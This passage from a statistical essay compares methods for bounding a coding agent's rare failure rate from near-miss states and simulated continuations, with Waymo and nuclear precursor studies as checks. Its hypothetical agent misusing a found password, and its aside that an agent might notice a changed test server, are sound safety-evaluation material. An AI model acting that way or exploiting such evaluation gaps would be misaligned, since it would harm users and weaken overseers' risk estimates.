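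The larger problem with 3.3 is that it treats the 2,000 continuations as independent, although they came from only 40 states. The evaluator can instead treat the 40 shares as the data. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a bound for the mean of independent values between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution:

$$\mu\le\bar f+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2K}}$$

With an error allowance of α = 0.025 and K = 40, the bound on μ is 0.05 + 0.215 = 0.265, and multiplying by 54.5 gives about 14. The result is still about 14 if the reach frequency gets 1% of the allowance and the danger gets 4%.

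This bound is valid if the states are drawn independently from those the agent encounters. It is so high because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable shares possible, half 0 and half 1, while most shares here are close to 0.

### Buehler's bounds and melding

Even when the two samples are independent, multiplying separate upper bounds gives a looser bound than necessary, because both probabilities are unlikely to be at their limits together. Buehler (1957), in *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters*, addressed this problem for two small probabilities. The evaluator first ranks every possible pair of counts from most to least reassuring. The evaluator then finds all pairs of probabilities that would produce a result at least as reassuring as the observed one at least 5% of the time. The largest product among these pairs is the 95% upper bound. Buehler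 showed that each ranking has a single set of tightest bounds, and published tables of 90% and 95% bounds based on the Poisson distribution.

Suppose 1,000 sessions of a new agent contained no near misses, and 1,000 continuations, each from a different state in a separate set of logs, produced no failures. These are the most reassuring results possible from samples of this size. If the reach frequency is $r$ and the average failure probability is $\mu$, the chance of getting both results is about $e^{-1000(r+\mu)}$, which is 5% when $r+\mu$ is 0.003. For a fixed sum, the product $r\mu$ is largest when $r$ and $\mu$ are equal, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.0015², or about 2.2 per million sessions.

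*Melding* is a more recent alternative from Fay, Proschan and Brittain (2014), in *Combining One-Sample Confidence Procedures for Inference in the Two-Sample Case*. For a product, it works like this:

1. Pick a confidence level at random between 0 and 100%, and calculate the exact upper bound for the first factor at that level.
2. Do the same for the second factor, with a new random level.
3. Multiply the two bounds.
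4. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the products.

For $x$ events in $n$ trials, the random bounds follow a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$, so a computer can draw them directly. The next table compares the methods on the two clean samples of 1,000.

| Method | 95% bound per million sessions |
|---|---|
| Two 97.5% bounds multiplied | 13.6 |
| Two 95% bounds multiplied | 8.9 |
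| Melding | 4.0 |
| Buehler, with this result ranked as most reassuring | 2.2 |

Buehler's bound is low here partly because of the ranking. A sample with no near misses and one failed continuation also has a product estimate of zero, but it comes later in the ranking and gets a higher bound. The evaluator must therefore choose the ranking before seeing the data. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), who review the related problem of comparing two proportions, cite Kabaila and Lloyd's result that the most efficient ranking for large samples uses an approximate upper bound. An evaluator could, for example, rank the pairs by their melded bounds.

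Melding was designed for quantities that increase with one probability and decrease with the other, such as a difference. A product also fits if the evaluator works with the share of sessions that do not reach a near-miss state. Fay and colleagues conjectured that melded bounds have the claimed coverage and supported this with simulations and extensive calculations. Fay and Hunsberger note that a rigorous proof is still needed.

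Melding also requires the two estimates to be independent, and the documentation of one R implementation, *meldtTest function*, warns that the results may be invalid if they are not. For 40 near misses and 100 failures in 2,000 continuations, melding gives an upper bound of 2.7, which is even lower than 3.3 and wrong for the same reason. Both Buehler's method and melding suit data with one continuation per state, or with states known to be equally dangerous.

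### Normal approximations

Another approach starts from a standard error that already includes the differences between states. The plain normal bound adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.89 = 3.5. Working with logarithms is usually better for a small rate, because the bound then allows more room above the estimate than below it:

$$U=\hat\theta\,\exp\!\left(1.645\,\frac{\text{SE}(\hat\theta)}{\hat\theta}\right)=2.0\times e^{1.645\times 0.447}\approx 4.2$$

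SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure* uses the same kind of formula for disease rates. The R function *ci.impt* also works on the log scale, but its variance formula treats every trial as independent, so it would give 2.7. Its documentation warns that the method performs poorly if the two samples have very different sizes, and here the sizes are 100,000 and 2,000.

Both normal bounds rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation for small evaluations of language models. They drew true success rates at random, simulated 80,000 data sets with 3 to 100 questions each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question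 right or every question wrong, the normal interval has zero width.

This matters even for a log of 100,000 sessions, because 99,990 of the session scores are zero and the other ten give about as much information as five real failures. Bowyer and colleagues point out that whether a sample is "large enough" depends heavily on context and is hard to know in advance. Their simulations drew rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so almost none were as low as 1 in 50,000, and the 92.5% can't be carried over to rare failures.

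We can calculate the coverage for the invented example by treating the simulated shares as the true probabilities and imagining many logs of this size. Each log would contain, on average, eight 0.10 states and two 0.60 states, so the true rate would be 2. About one log in seven would contain no 0.60 states. A log with eight 0.10 states and no 0.60 states gives a log-scale bound of 1.4, well below the true rate. Over all such logs, the coverage is about 87% for the log-scale bound and 86% for the plain one. The product of exact bounds that gave 3.3 has slightly lower coverage, roughly 84%.

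### Counting failures exactly

The evaluator can avoid approximations by going back to counts. If sessions are independent, the number of logged failures follows a binomial distribution with parameters $N$ and θ, which is almost the same as a Poisson distribution for rare failures. The exact bound for two failures is the rate at which two or fewer would have a chance of 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)=0.05$$

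Solving the equation gives an upper bound of λ = 6.3 failures per 100,000 sessions. With one failure, the bound would be 4.7 per 100,000, and with none, the equation reduces to the 3/N rule.

One continuation from each state is as informative as the original endings, so the evaluator could instead count failures among the first continuations from the 40 states. If two of these fail, the bound is again 6.3. The evaluator has to choose which continuation to use beforehand, since they could otherwise pick whichever of the 50 sets of continuations has the fewest failures.

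Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval over the exact one, which they consider too conservative. Wilson's approximation works well when success rates are spread between 0 and 1. For a very rare failure, its one-sided upper bound is 2.7 per 100,000 when no failures occur. If the true rate is just above this bound, 6.7% of logs will still contain no failures and give a bound that is too low. Coverage then falls to about 93%, so exact bounds are safer here.

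### The gamma method

An exact count uses only one of the 50 continuations per state. A method from epidemiology can use them all. *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997) gives bounds for disease rates adjusted to a standard age distribution. Such a rate is a weighted sum of counts, with one count and one weight for each age group.

The product estimate has the same form. With 50 continuations per state, the possible non-zero session scores are 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1. The numbers of sessions with each score are very nearly independent Poisson counts, and the total score is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its score. The variation in the counts includes the random variation in the continuations, so the evaluator doesn't have to treat the simulated shares as exact.

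The calculation needs three numbers: the total score $y=\sum f_i=2.0$, the sum of squares $v=\sum f_i^2=0.80$, and the largest score $w$ that one session could have. The bound is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves for positive quantities, with

$$\text{shape}=\frac{(y+w)^2}{v+w^2},\qquad\text{scale}=\frac{v+w^2}{y+w}$$

A session's score is at most 1, so the shape is 9/1.8 = 5 and the scale is 1.8/3 = 0.6. The 95th percentile is 5.5, and dividing by $N$ gives an upper bound of 5.5 failures per 100,000 sessions. If the two logged failures were the only non-zero scores and each counted as 1, the same formula would give 6.3, which matches the exact upper bound for a count of two.

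Adding $w$ allows for the next event, which could be worse than anything in the log. Replacing $w$ with 0.6, the largest share observed, would lower the bound to 4.6. This would be a mistake, because a future session might reach a state that always leads to failure.

Fay and Feuer give a medical example of the same danger. They calculated an age-adjusted rate of Down syndrome among children who were at least the fifth born to their mothers. Mothers under 20 had only 327 of these births, with no cases. But the standard population contained many young mothers, so this group's weight was more than 30 times that of any other group. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000 births, and a single case in the youngest group would have raised it to 110.2. Two competing methods gave upper limits of about 84, while the gamma method gave 188.

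They then simulated 10,000 data sets with a plausible non-zero rate for the youngest group. The competing upper limits were too low in 16% and 20% of the data sets, when the target was at most 2.5%. The gamma limit was never too low. A coding agent's log has the same weakness if it happens to contain no examples of a rare and very dangerous kind of state.

The gamma method has no general proof either. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* (2022) compared it with three modifications that give narrower intervals. Only the original kept at least 95% coverage in every setting, including sparse county death records, though its intervals were often too wide. One modification replaces the largest weight with an average over all possible weights. That would lower the bound here to about 4.5, but it in effect assumes that the next unfamiliar state will be only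 moderately dangerous.

### Betting bounds

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a method with proven coverage that doesn't require a Poisson distribution. The method works for any values between 0 and 1. It tests each possible mean $m$ with an imaginary series of bets that are fair if the true mean is $m$. In that case, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 5% chance of ever having 20, so the evaluator can rule out $m$ if the gambler's money reaches 20 units.

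For an upper bound, the gambler bets that scores will be lower than $m$. The most aggressive bet that can't lead to debt multiplies the gambler's money by $(1-f)/(1-m)$ after a session with score $f$. Each zero therefore adds slightly to the money, and each high score removes much of it. Setting the total to 20 and solving for $m$ gives, for rare failures,

$$U\approx\frac{\ln 20-\sum_i\ln(1-f_i)}{N}$$

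In the invented data, the eight 0.10 states add 0.84 to the numerator and the two 0.60 states add 1.83. The bound is (3.00 + 0.84 + 1.83)/100,000, or 5.7 per 100,000.

This bound is close to the gamma result. Its guarantee also covers every point in the series of bets, so a company can recalculate the bound each day and stop collecting logs once it is low enough. With an exact count or the gamma method, stopping at a favourable moment would reduce the coverage.

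If every continuation from some state fails, that state's score is 1, a gambler making the aggressive bet loses everything, and there is no useful bound. Staking only 90% as much keeps the bound finite whatever the scores are. The bound becomes $[\ln 20-\sum\ln(1-0.9f_i)]/(0.9N)$, which is 5.9 for the invented data. The evaluator has to choose the size of the bet before seeing the scores it applies to.

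Hoeffding's inequality is a special case of betting, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), but its implied bets suit values that vary a lot. Applied directly to all 100,000 session scores, it gives a bound of 389 per 100,000. The aggressive bet works much better because nearly all the scores are zero. The aggressive bet can also replace Hoeffding's inequality in the product of two bounds. For the 40 shares at 97.5%, it limits μ to 0.147 instead of 0.265, which lowers the product from 14 to 8.0. Betting on whole sessions is still better because it doesn't split the error allowance.

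The invented log contains no failures that bypass the entry rule, so including such failures would not change the session scores. The gamma bound of 5.5 and the betting bound of 5.7 therefore apply to the agent's total failure rate, provided the company would have noticed any failure that bypassed the rule. Adding two separate 97.5% bounds, one for failures that bypass the rule and one for those that don't, would give 9.8 with the gamma method.

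### Resampling whole sessions

The *bootstrap* draws new data sets from the existing one to estimate how much a result would vary. For the product estimate, a computer draws 100,000 sessions from the log at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages their scores. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the 95th percentile of the averages is the upper confidence bound. Each session has to keep its continuations, because drawing from the 2,000 continuations separately would again treat them as independent.

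The result is 3.6. The method is easy to use with complicated weights, and it preserves any link between how often states occur and how dangerous they are. But it can only resample states already in the log. If the log had contained the eight 0.10 states and neither of the 0.60 states, the bound would have been 1.3. In the imagined series of logs used above, its coverage is about 87%, similar to that of the normal bounds. With no failures, every resampled average is zero, and so is the bound.

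Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals had poor coverage in small samples, even with 10,000 resamples per interval, so using more resamples would not help.

### Bayesian products

A Bayesian evaluator updates a prior distribution for each factor, draws many pairs of values from the updated distributions, and multiplies each pair. The 95th percentile of the products is the bound. Unlike the bounds above, it means that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower, given the prior and the model.

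With a uniform prior for each factor, and with all continuations treated as independent, the bound is 2.7. Multiplying two posterior distributions doesn't correct for the 40 states, so the model has to include the differences between them. One simple way is to sort the states into kinds and estimate how often each kind occurs. Taking the simulated shares of 0.10 and 0.60 as exact, the bound depends on the prior as follows:

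| Prior for how often each kind occurs | 95% bound |
|---|---|
| Adds nothing to the logged counts | 3.7 |
| Acts like one extra logged state of each dangerous kind | 4.7 |
| The same, plus one state of an unseen kind that always fails | 6.5 |

Every row uses the same data, but because only ten states produced any failures, the choice of prior can nearly double the bound. Evaluators should therefore report results for several priors, including at least one that allows for an unseen kind of state.

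Bayesian intervals did well in tests by Bowyer and colleagues. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. But the main tests drew the true rates from the same distribution used as the prior, which favours the Bayesian method because its average coverage is then correct by construction. With mismatched priors, coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal intervals. This is encouraging for ordinary benchmarks, but an evaluator estimating a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 can't assume that the same priors will work.

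### Several near misses from one user

All these bounds assume that sessions are independent. If both 0.60 states came from one user, as in an earlier example, using the clustered standard error raises the log-scale bound from 4.2 to 5.5.

For the gamma method, the evaluator adds up each user's scores, and $w$ must be the largest total that one user could contribute. If the company can justify a limit of 2, the bound is 8.5. But a customer who runs the agent 300 times on a project with a forgotten password could contribute 300 failures. The company could limit this by stopping a customer's sessions after the first failure.

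### When nothing failed

Now suppose that none of the 100,000 sessions failed, and none of the 2,000 continuations from the 40 near-miss states did either. The product estimate, the plain normal bound and the bootstrap bound are then all zero, and the log-scale bound is undefined because zero has no logarithm.

An evaluator might apply the 3/N rule to the continuations. This limits the failure probability to 3/2,000, or 0.0015, and multiplying by the reach frequency gives

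$$\frac{40}{100{,}000}\times 0.0015=\frac{0.06}{100{,}000}$$

Splitting the error allowance between the two factors raises the bound to 0.10 per 100,000. Both bounds are 30 to 50 times lower than the 3 per 100,000 that the clean log alone supports.

The figure of 0.06 is a valid bound on a narrower quantity, the expected number of failures from the 40 logged states. If those states had failure probabilities $p_i$, the expected number is $\sum p_i$. The chance that all 2,000 continuations would succeed is then at most $e^{-50\sum p_i}$, which falls to 5% when $\sum p_i$ is 0.06. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that $\sum p_i$ was at most 0.06, however much the states differed. This bound applies only to the logged sessions, and future sessions may reach other states.

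One kind of state might always end in failure but occur in only 3 of every 100,000 sessions. For example, the agent might find a script with the password already filled in, so that running the tests logs the agent in automatically. The number of such sessions in a log of 100,000 sessions has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, so the probability that the log contains none is $e^{-3}$, or about one in twenty. If all other states were harmless, the evaluator would then see the clean results described here even though the true failure rate was 3 per 100,000.

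Suppose a method reports a bound below 3 per 100,000, such as 2, whenever the results are clean. If the dangerous kind occurs in 2.5 of every 100,000 sessions, a clean log appears about 8% of the time, and the bound is too low each time. The method's coverage is therefore at most about 92%. Unless the evaluator makes some assumption about unseen states, no valid 95% method can reliably report a bound below about 3 per 100,000 when 100,000 sessions produce clean results.

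Running 5,000 continuations from each of the 40 states would not change this, because those states don't include the dangerous kind. When nothing failed, the exact count, the gamma method with $w=1$ and the aggressive betting bound all give 3.0, while the Hoeffding product gives 12.

### Assumptions that allow a lower bound

A smaller upper bound is possible if the company can justify an assumption about the states it hasn't seen. The strongest assumption is that every near-miss state is equally dangerous, which permits the bound of 0.06, or 0.10 with the split allowance. Clean results provide little support for this assumption. If a dangerous kind made up 7% of all near-miss states, a sample of 40 would miss it about one time in twenty. To justify the assumption, the evaluator would need many more states or a reason based on how the agent works.

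A weaker assumption is that no state has a failure probability above $q$. The largest possible score is then $q$, and the gamma bound for clean results falls from 3 to $3q$. Suppose the database server refuses 80% of the agent's logins at random, whatever the agent does, and the agent gets only one attempt. Then $q$ is 0.2 and the bound is 0.6. A restriction that the agent can't influence is good evidence for such a limit. A monitor's average success rate in tests is much weaker evidence, because the monitor might miss every attempt in certain unusual states.

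The company could also assume that its log already contains every kind of state that matters. Other logs can support this assumption even if their states can't be restored. Suppose the company defines the kinds by features recorded up to the near-miss state, then searches a million older sessions and finds no new kinds. By the 3/N rule, unseen kinds then occur in at most 0.3 of every 100,000 sessions, and can add no more than that to the failure rate. This bound holds only if the older sessions involve similar work and the detector can recognise unfamiliar kinds of near miss. The evaluator still needs a separate bound for the kinds already listed, and the two bounds must share the error allowance.

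Finally, the evaluator could assume that the failure probabilities follow a smooth curve, such as the beta distribution used for partial pooling. The logged states then provide information about the unlogged ones. But if no continuation failed, the data barely constrain the upper end of the curve, so the prior largely determines the bound. Near misses from an earlier version of the agent, or from similar agents, would help the evaluator choose that prior.

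If the company relies on any of these assumptions, it should report the bound with and without that assumption. For example, it could report that the failure rate is at most 0.6 per 100,000 if the server refuses 80% of logins, and at most 3 per 100,000 otherwise. Readers can then see how much the bound depends on the server.

### Choosing a method

The evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results. Calculating two 95% bounds and reporting the lower one guarantees only 90% coverage. If both methods seem reasonable, the evaluator can calculate each bound at 97.5% and report the lower. At that level, the gamma method gives 6.1 and the exact bound for two failures is 7.2, so the company would report 6.1.

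The gamma method is a good default for most logs like the invented one, with a few dozen near misses and many continuations from each. Its upper bound is only modestly lower than the one from direct counting, 5.5 compared with 6.3, because both methods have to allow for a future state that is worse than any in the log.

| Method | Invented data | Nothing failed | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
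| Two exact 97.5% bounds multiplied, continuations treated as independent | 3.3 | 0.10 | One continuation per state, or states known to be equally dangerous |
| Melding, continuations treated as independent | 2.7 | 0.06 | The same, with the two factors estimated from separate samples |
| Exact bound for reaching a state, Hoeffding bound for the danger | 14 | 12 | Hundreds of states, with the reach frequency taken from a separate log of the same work |
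| Plain normal bound | 3.5 | 0 | Large numbers of dangerous states, none of which dominates |
| Log-scale normal bound with per-state variance | 4.2 | None | Dozens of dangerous states, none of which dominates |
| Bootstrap of whole sessions | 3.6 | 0 | Many dangerous states and complicated weights |
| Exact count of failures | 6.3 | 3.0 | States that can't be restored, or only one continuation from each |
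| Gamma method, largest score 1 | 5.5 | 3.0 | Few near misses, with many continuations from each |
| Betting on whole sessions | 5.7 | 3.0 | Few near misses, with the bound recalculated as logs arrive |
| Bayesian model with an unseen kind that always fails | 6.5 | 3.0, set by the prior | Few near misses, with good evidence from similar agents |

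## Checking the estimate against real outcomes

The upper bounds in the previous section assume that the simulation is accurate, except for the one based on the exact count of logged failures. If real sessions fail twice as often as continuations from the same states, the true failure rate is twice what the simulation implies, and the other bounds don't allow for the difference. An evaluator can check for such an error by comparing the continuations with what happened in the real sessions.

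### Logged failures and simulated failures

Each near-miss state comes from a real session, and if nobody stopped that session, its ending shows one real outcome from that state. Write $O$ for the number of these sessions that failed. If the simulation is accurate, we should expect about

$$E=\sum_i f_i$$

failures, where $f_i$ is the share of continuations from state $i$ that failed. In the invented data, $E$ is 8 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 = 2.0, and two sessions really failed. The real-to-simulated ratio $O/E$ is therefore exactly 1.

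This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. With two observed failures, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected count is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the predicted count of 2.0 gives a ratio between about 0.12 and 3.6, so real failures could be anywhere from eight times rarer than simulated ones to 3.6 times as common.

The check can easily miss a serious error. If the simulated shares were exactly right, the 40 sessions would produce at most four failures 98% of the time, so the evaluator would need to see at least five to suspect that the simulation underestimates failures. Suppose the simulator always lets the failing test pass in the 30 states with no simulated failures, but in reality the agent would misuse the password with probability 1/15 in each. The real failure rate would be double the estimate, but the log would contain five or more failures only 36%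 of the time.

It also helps to look at which sessions failed. If both failures came from the two 0.60 states, as assumed earlier, the simulator has probably ranked the states well. If all 40 states were equally dangerous, two failures would fall on that particular pair only once in 780 times. But a single real failure from any of the 30 clean states would be a warning that the simulator may be wrong, because their 1,500 clean continuations limit the expected number of failures from those states to 0.06, with 95% confidence, if the simulation is accurate.

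The check is harder when some sessions ended early. If a power cut ended a session, the evaluator can leave its state out of both $O$ and $E$. But if engineers step in when the agent seems about to log in, the remaining sessions are the safer ones, and the simulator will seem to overestimate the risk. The simulated continuations then need to include the same intervention.

### Adding simulator error to the bound

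Write κ for the true failure rate divided by the rate that endless accurate sampling from the simulator would give. If $U_{\text{sim}}$ is an upper bound on the simulated rate and $\kappa_U$ is an upper bound on κ, then

$$U=\kappa_U\times U_{\text{sim}}$$

is an upper bound on the true rate. The two bounds must share the error allowance. At 97.5%, the gamma method gives 6.1 per 100,000 for the invented data, and the two logged failures limit κ to 3.6, assuming it is the same for states not yet logged. The product is 22 per 100,000, while simply counting the two failures gives 6.3.

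The algebra shows why the simulation doesn't help here. Correcting the product estimate by the observed ratio gives

$$\frac{\sum f_i}{N}\times\frac{O}{\sum f_i}=\frac{O}{N}$$

The simulated failures cancel out, leaving the direct count. Multiplying the two upper bounds is even worse, because it allows twice for the uncertainty from having few dangerous sessions. If the same few outcomes are the only evidence for the simulator, the evaluator should report the direct count and its bound.

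Even good evidence for the simulator might not be enough in this example. The gamma bound is 5.5 and the direct bound is 6.3, so any factor above about 1.15 removes the advantage. More simulator error is tolerable when simulation gives a much lower bound than counting. With the database server that refuses 80% of logins, the bounds after a clean result were 0.6 and 3, so the factor could be almost 5. The factor is also useful when there is no direct count, such as when engineers stopped every dangerous session or the company hasn't released the model yet.

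Multiplying by a factor can't correct a simulated probability of zero. The evaluator can instead add an allowance δ to the average failure probability, which raises the bound by $\delta K/N$. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the live rate was up to 0.8 percentage points above the prediction. An allowance of that size would raise the bound here by 0.3 failures per 100,000 sessions.

### Evidence for a smaller factor

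More common outcomes can test the simulator more precisely. In the earlier example, 10 of the 40 logged sessions went on to write the password into a command. If a quarter of the continuations do the same, the simulator predicts 10 such sessions, which matches the log. The interval for the ratio is then 0.48 to 1.8, much narrower than the one for failures. But this checks only part of the path, because the simulator could still be wrong about how often the agent runs the command.

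The earlier comparison of ordinary behaviour can also supply a factor. Suppose the agent runs a command with a permitted credential in 460 of 10,000 logged sessions and in 400 of 10,000 continuations from the same tasks. The ratio is 1.15, and its upper limit is about 1.3. Using 1.3 for password misuse assumes the simulator is equally accurate for both behaviours.

Testing several behaviours gives some idea of how risky that assumption is. If an evaluator has measured the ratio precisely for 20 behaviours, and a new behaviour is like a random draw from the same group, the new ratio has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all the others. The highest of the 20 measured ratios is therefore roughly a 95% upper bound. For OpenAI's 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, that bound would have been a factor of 21, far above the typical error.

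A live test is more direct. The company could restore the 40 states in the real environment, but with a database server that records login attempts and refuses them. Ten live runs from each state would produce 20 attempts if the simulator were accurate. If there were 22, the upper limit on the ratio would be about 1.7. That result would be strong evidence about the logged states, as long as the agent didn't notice the changed server before trying to log in. It would be weaker evidence about other states, and it couldn't reduce the uncertainty about which states future sessions will reach, because the test reuses the same 40.

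### Waymo's simulated collisions

The self-driving car company Waymo had to rely on simulation because its safety drivers were there to prevent collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained driver at the wheel. Whenever the driver took over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise.

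The simulation worked like this:

1. Waymo's software started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, with the recorded sensor data, and drove a simulated car for a few more seconds.
2. The analysts checked whether the simulated car would ever overlap with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that path with the output of a model of human collision avoidance, which braked or swerved after a set response time.
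4. If the two still touched, they counted a contact and estimated its severity.

The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. In the recording, the car behind never brakes. If the simulation kept the first car slowing but replayed the recorded motion of the car behind, it would show a collision that the driver behind would probably have avoided.

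The analysts used the software that each car had been running at the time. Newer software might have avoided more of the contacts, but Waymo had improved it using these same takeovers, so its results would have been misleading. A company would have the same problem if it retrained its coding agent on 40 near-miss states and then estimated the new agent's failure rate from those states.

The report counted 47 contacts, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Twenty really happened and 27 occurred only in simulation. Two of the real contacts would have been worse if the driver hadn't taken over, so Schwall and colleagues scored them by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 real and 29 simulated:

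| Estimated severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Light injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Light injury possible, with an airbag | 3 | 5 |
| All contacts | 18 | 29 |

Of the 17 contacts that might have injured someone, 13 happened only in simulation because the company's drivers had prevented them. If the company had counted only real contacts, it would have missed most of the serious ones.

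For simplicity, the model of other road users produced a single response to each situation, so every takeover scored either 0 (no contact) or 1 (contact). This can bias the total. If 1,000 takeovers each had a 2% chance of contact, we would expect 20 contacts, but a model that always chose a typical response might produce none. The simulation found 27 contacts, and more than 99.9% of the simulated takeovers ended without contact, so there were over 27,000 takeovers. If those scored 0 had an average chance of contact of one in a thousand, they would add at least 27 contacts to the total.

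The simulations could also count collisions that wouldn't have happened. In one, a car in the wrong lane hit the Waymo car head-on. The Waymo car had stopped, but the analysts assumed that the other driver was impaired or tired and wouldn't react. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some apparently harmless takeovers might have ended in a collision. They suggest giving each takeover a range of possible outcomes, as the coding agent's continuations do.

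### Counting Waymo's contacts without a driver

Waymo could test the estimate directly once its cars ran without safety drivers. The 2020 report covered only 65,000 driverless miles, with one collision. The driving with safety drivers had 46 contacts, or about 7.5 per million miles, which predicts 0.5 contacts in 65,000 miles. With one observed, the real-to-simulated ratio could be from 0.05 to 11. Waymo also chose the end of the driverless period to include this collision, so the count isn't a fair sample.

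Victor, Kusano and colleagues later counted 20 contacts across one million driverless miles in parts of Arizona and California (*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*). No injuries were reported, and nine contacts caused no damage. Only two were comparable to the crashes in a national database of police-reported collisions in which at least one vehicle needed towing.

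Twenty contacts is 2.7 times the predicted 7.5, too large a difference to be due to chance alone. But this doesn't show that the simulation's estimate was too low, because the roads and the period were different, and 40% of the contacts involved parking.

The types of contact suggest a different error, one that comparing only the totals would miss. The 2020 report had 15 angled collisions, the kind that typically happen at intersections, and 14 of these were simulated. At that rate, a million miles should produce about 2.5, but none of the 20 driverless contacts involved an intersection. If the rate hadn't changed, this would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The simulation may have overestimated how often these collisions happen, or Waymo may have improved the software.

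### Core damage estimates and one accident

The nuclear precursor programme had only one accident to compare with its estimate. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) estimated 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³ severe core damage events per reactor-year for 1969–1979. Sattison gives the programme's estimate as 2.3 × 10⁻³ for that period and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, 14 times lower, for 1980–1981.

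Reactors in the study ran for 432 reactor-years in the first period, and one of them, at Three Mile Island, suffered severe core damage. That is a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which matches the estimate. The programme included the Three Mile Island accident in its estimate with a probability of 1, so the match is not an independent check.

At the upper end of the range, the estimate adds up as follows. The last column gives the recalculation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), using the event-by-event figures that Basin and colleagues reproduce:

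| Precursors | Sum of probabilities in the study | INPO's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1.0 | (an actual accident) |
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 0.39 | below 0.004 |
| Loss of instruments at Rancho Seco, 1978 | 0.25 | below 0.0004 |
| The other 49 significant events | about 0.30 | below about 0.03 |

The comparison is fairer if Three Mile Island is left out of both the predicted and the observed counts. The study's probabilities then predict 0.94 accidents, and none happened. Seeing no accidents would have a chance of about one in three if those probabilities were right, and about 97% if INPO's were. The record therefore favours INPO's figures by a factor of about three, which is weak evidence for choosing between numbers that differ by a factor of 30 or more.

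### The industry's objections

INPO concluded that the study's estimate was 30 times too high. Minogue (1983) summarised INPO's reasoning for the NRC in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*. INPO argued that the event trees didn't adequately represent the actual equipment, that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the chosen failures weren't relevant.

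INPO had also changed the calculation in ways that lowered the result. It counted reactor-years into 1982 but added no precursors from after 1979, which is like adding June's sessions to $N$ without looking for June's near misses. It also included the expected benefit of repairs that followed Three Mile Island and other accidents. Including that benefit may be sensible for predicting future risk, but it doesn't show that the estimate for the 1970s was wrong.

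If the rate in the 1970s had been 30 times lower than 2.3 × 10⁻³, the chance of an accident in 432 reactor-years would have been about 3%. This is not a fair test of INPO's position, because the analysts chose the period knowing what had happened in it. The programme began less than three months after Three Mile Island, so its data were certain to include the accident, much as Waymo's driverless period was certain to include its collision.

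The study's contractors also accepted that their estimate might be too high, but by less. According to the minutes of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, ACRS (1983), Minarick said the true figure could be three times lower because the event trees had treated related failures as independent. After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³. Basin and colleagues considered the frequency an indicator of past performance rather than an accurate estimate, but they weren't fully independent because their company had done much of the original work.

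Minogue considered the core damage frequency the least reliable of the programme's results, because the further an event lies along the event tree, the more its estimated frequency depends on calculation instead of observation. The same is true of the coding agent, because the company observes how often the agent finds a password but mostly has to simulate what happens next.

### What the accident record can decide

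The accident record can rule out very high rates more easily than it can confirm low ones. One accident in 432 reactor-years gives a 95% interval from about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻² per reactor-year. That interval spans more than a factor of 200 and includes both the study's estimate and a rate 30 times lower.

It can't confirm the fall after 1979 either. By the 3/N rule, ruling out the old rate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ would take about 1,300 reactor-years without an accident, and showing that the rate was no higher than 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ would take nearly 19,000. The first study covered only 432 reactor-years over eleven years.

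Much of the apparent fall also comes from Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. Without these three events, the upper estimate for 1969–1979 drops from 4.5 × 10⁻³ to about 7 × 10⁻⁴, only four times the later figure. The second study had eight precursors with a conditional probability above one in a thousand, compared with about 50 in the first. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reported an apparent downward trend, but the foreword to their study advises great caution because severe events are rare.

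The record is more useful for checking the earlier steps in an accident, because they happen more often. Cottrell and colleagues compared the observed and expected numbers of occurrences for 1980–1981, with confidence bounds. For the coding agent, the equivalent is the check on how often it writes a password into a command.

### Whether near misses predict accidents

Road engineers also use near misses to estimate risk. They might have to wait years for enough accidents at a junction, but they can watch it for a few days and count *traffic conflicts*, in which road users nearly collide. The method is useful only if conflicts predict accidents.

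*Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Hauer and Garder, 1986) proposes a definition of validity for such indirect measures, and develops and tries out a statistical method for measuring it from real data. Engineers can also use the results to compare how well the many versions of the technique work, instead of arguing about whether conflicts are valid in general.

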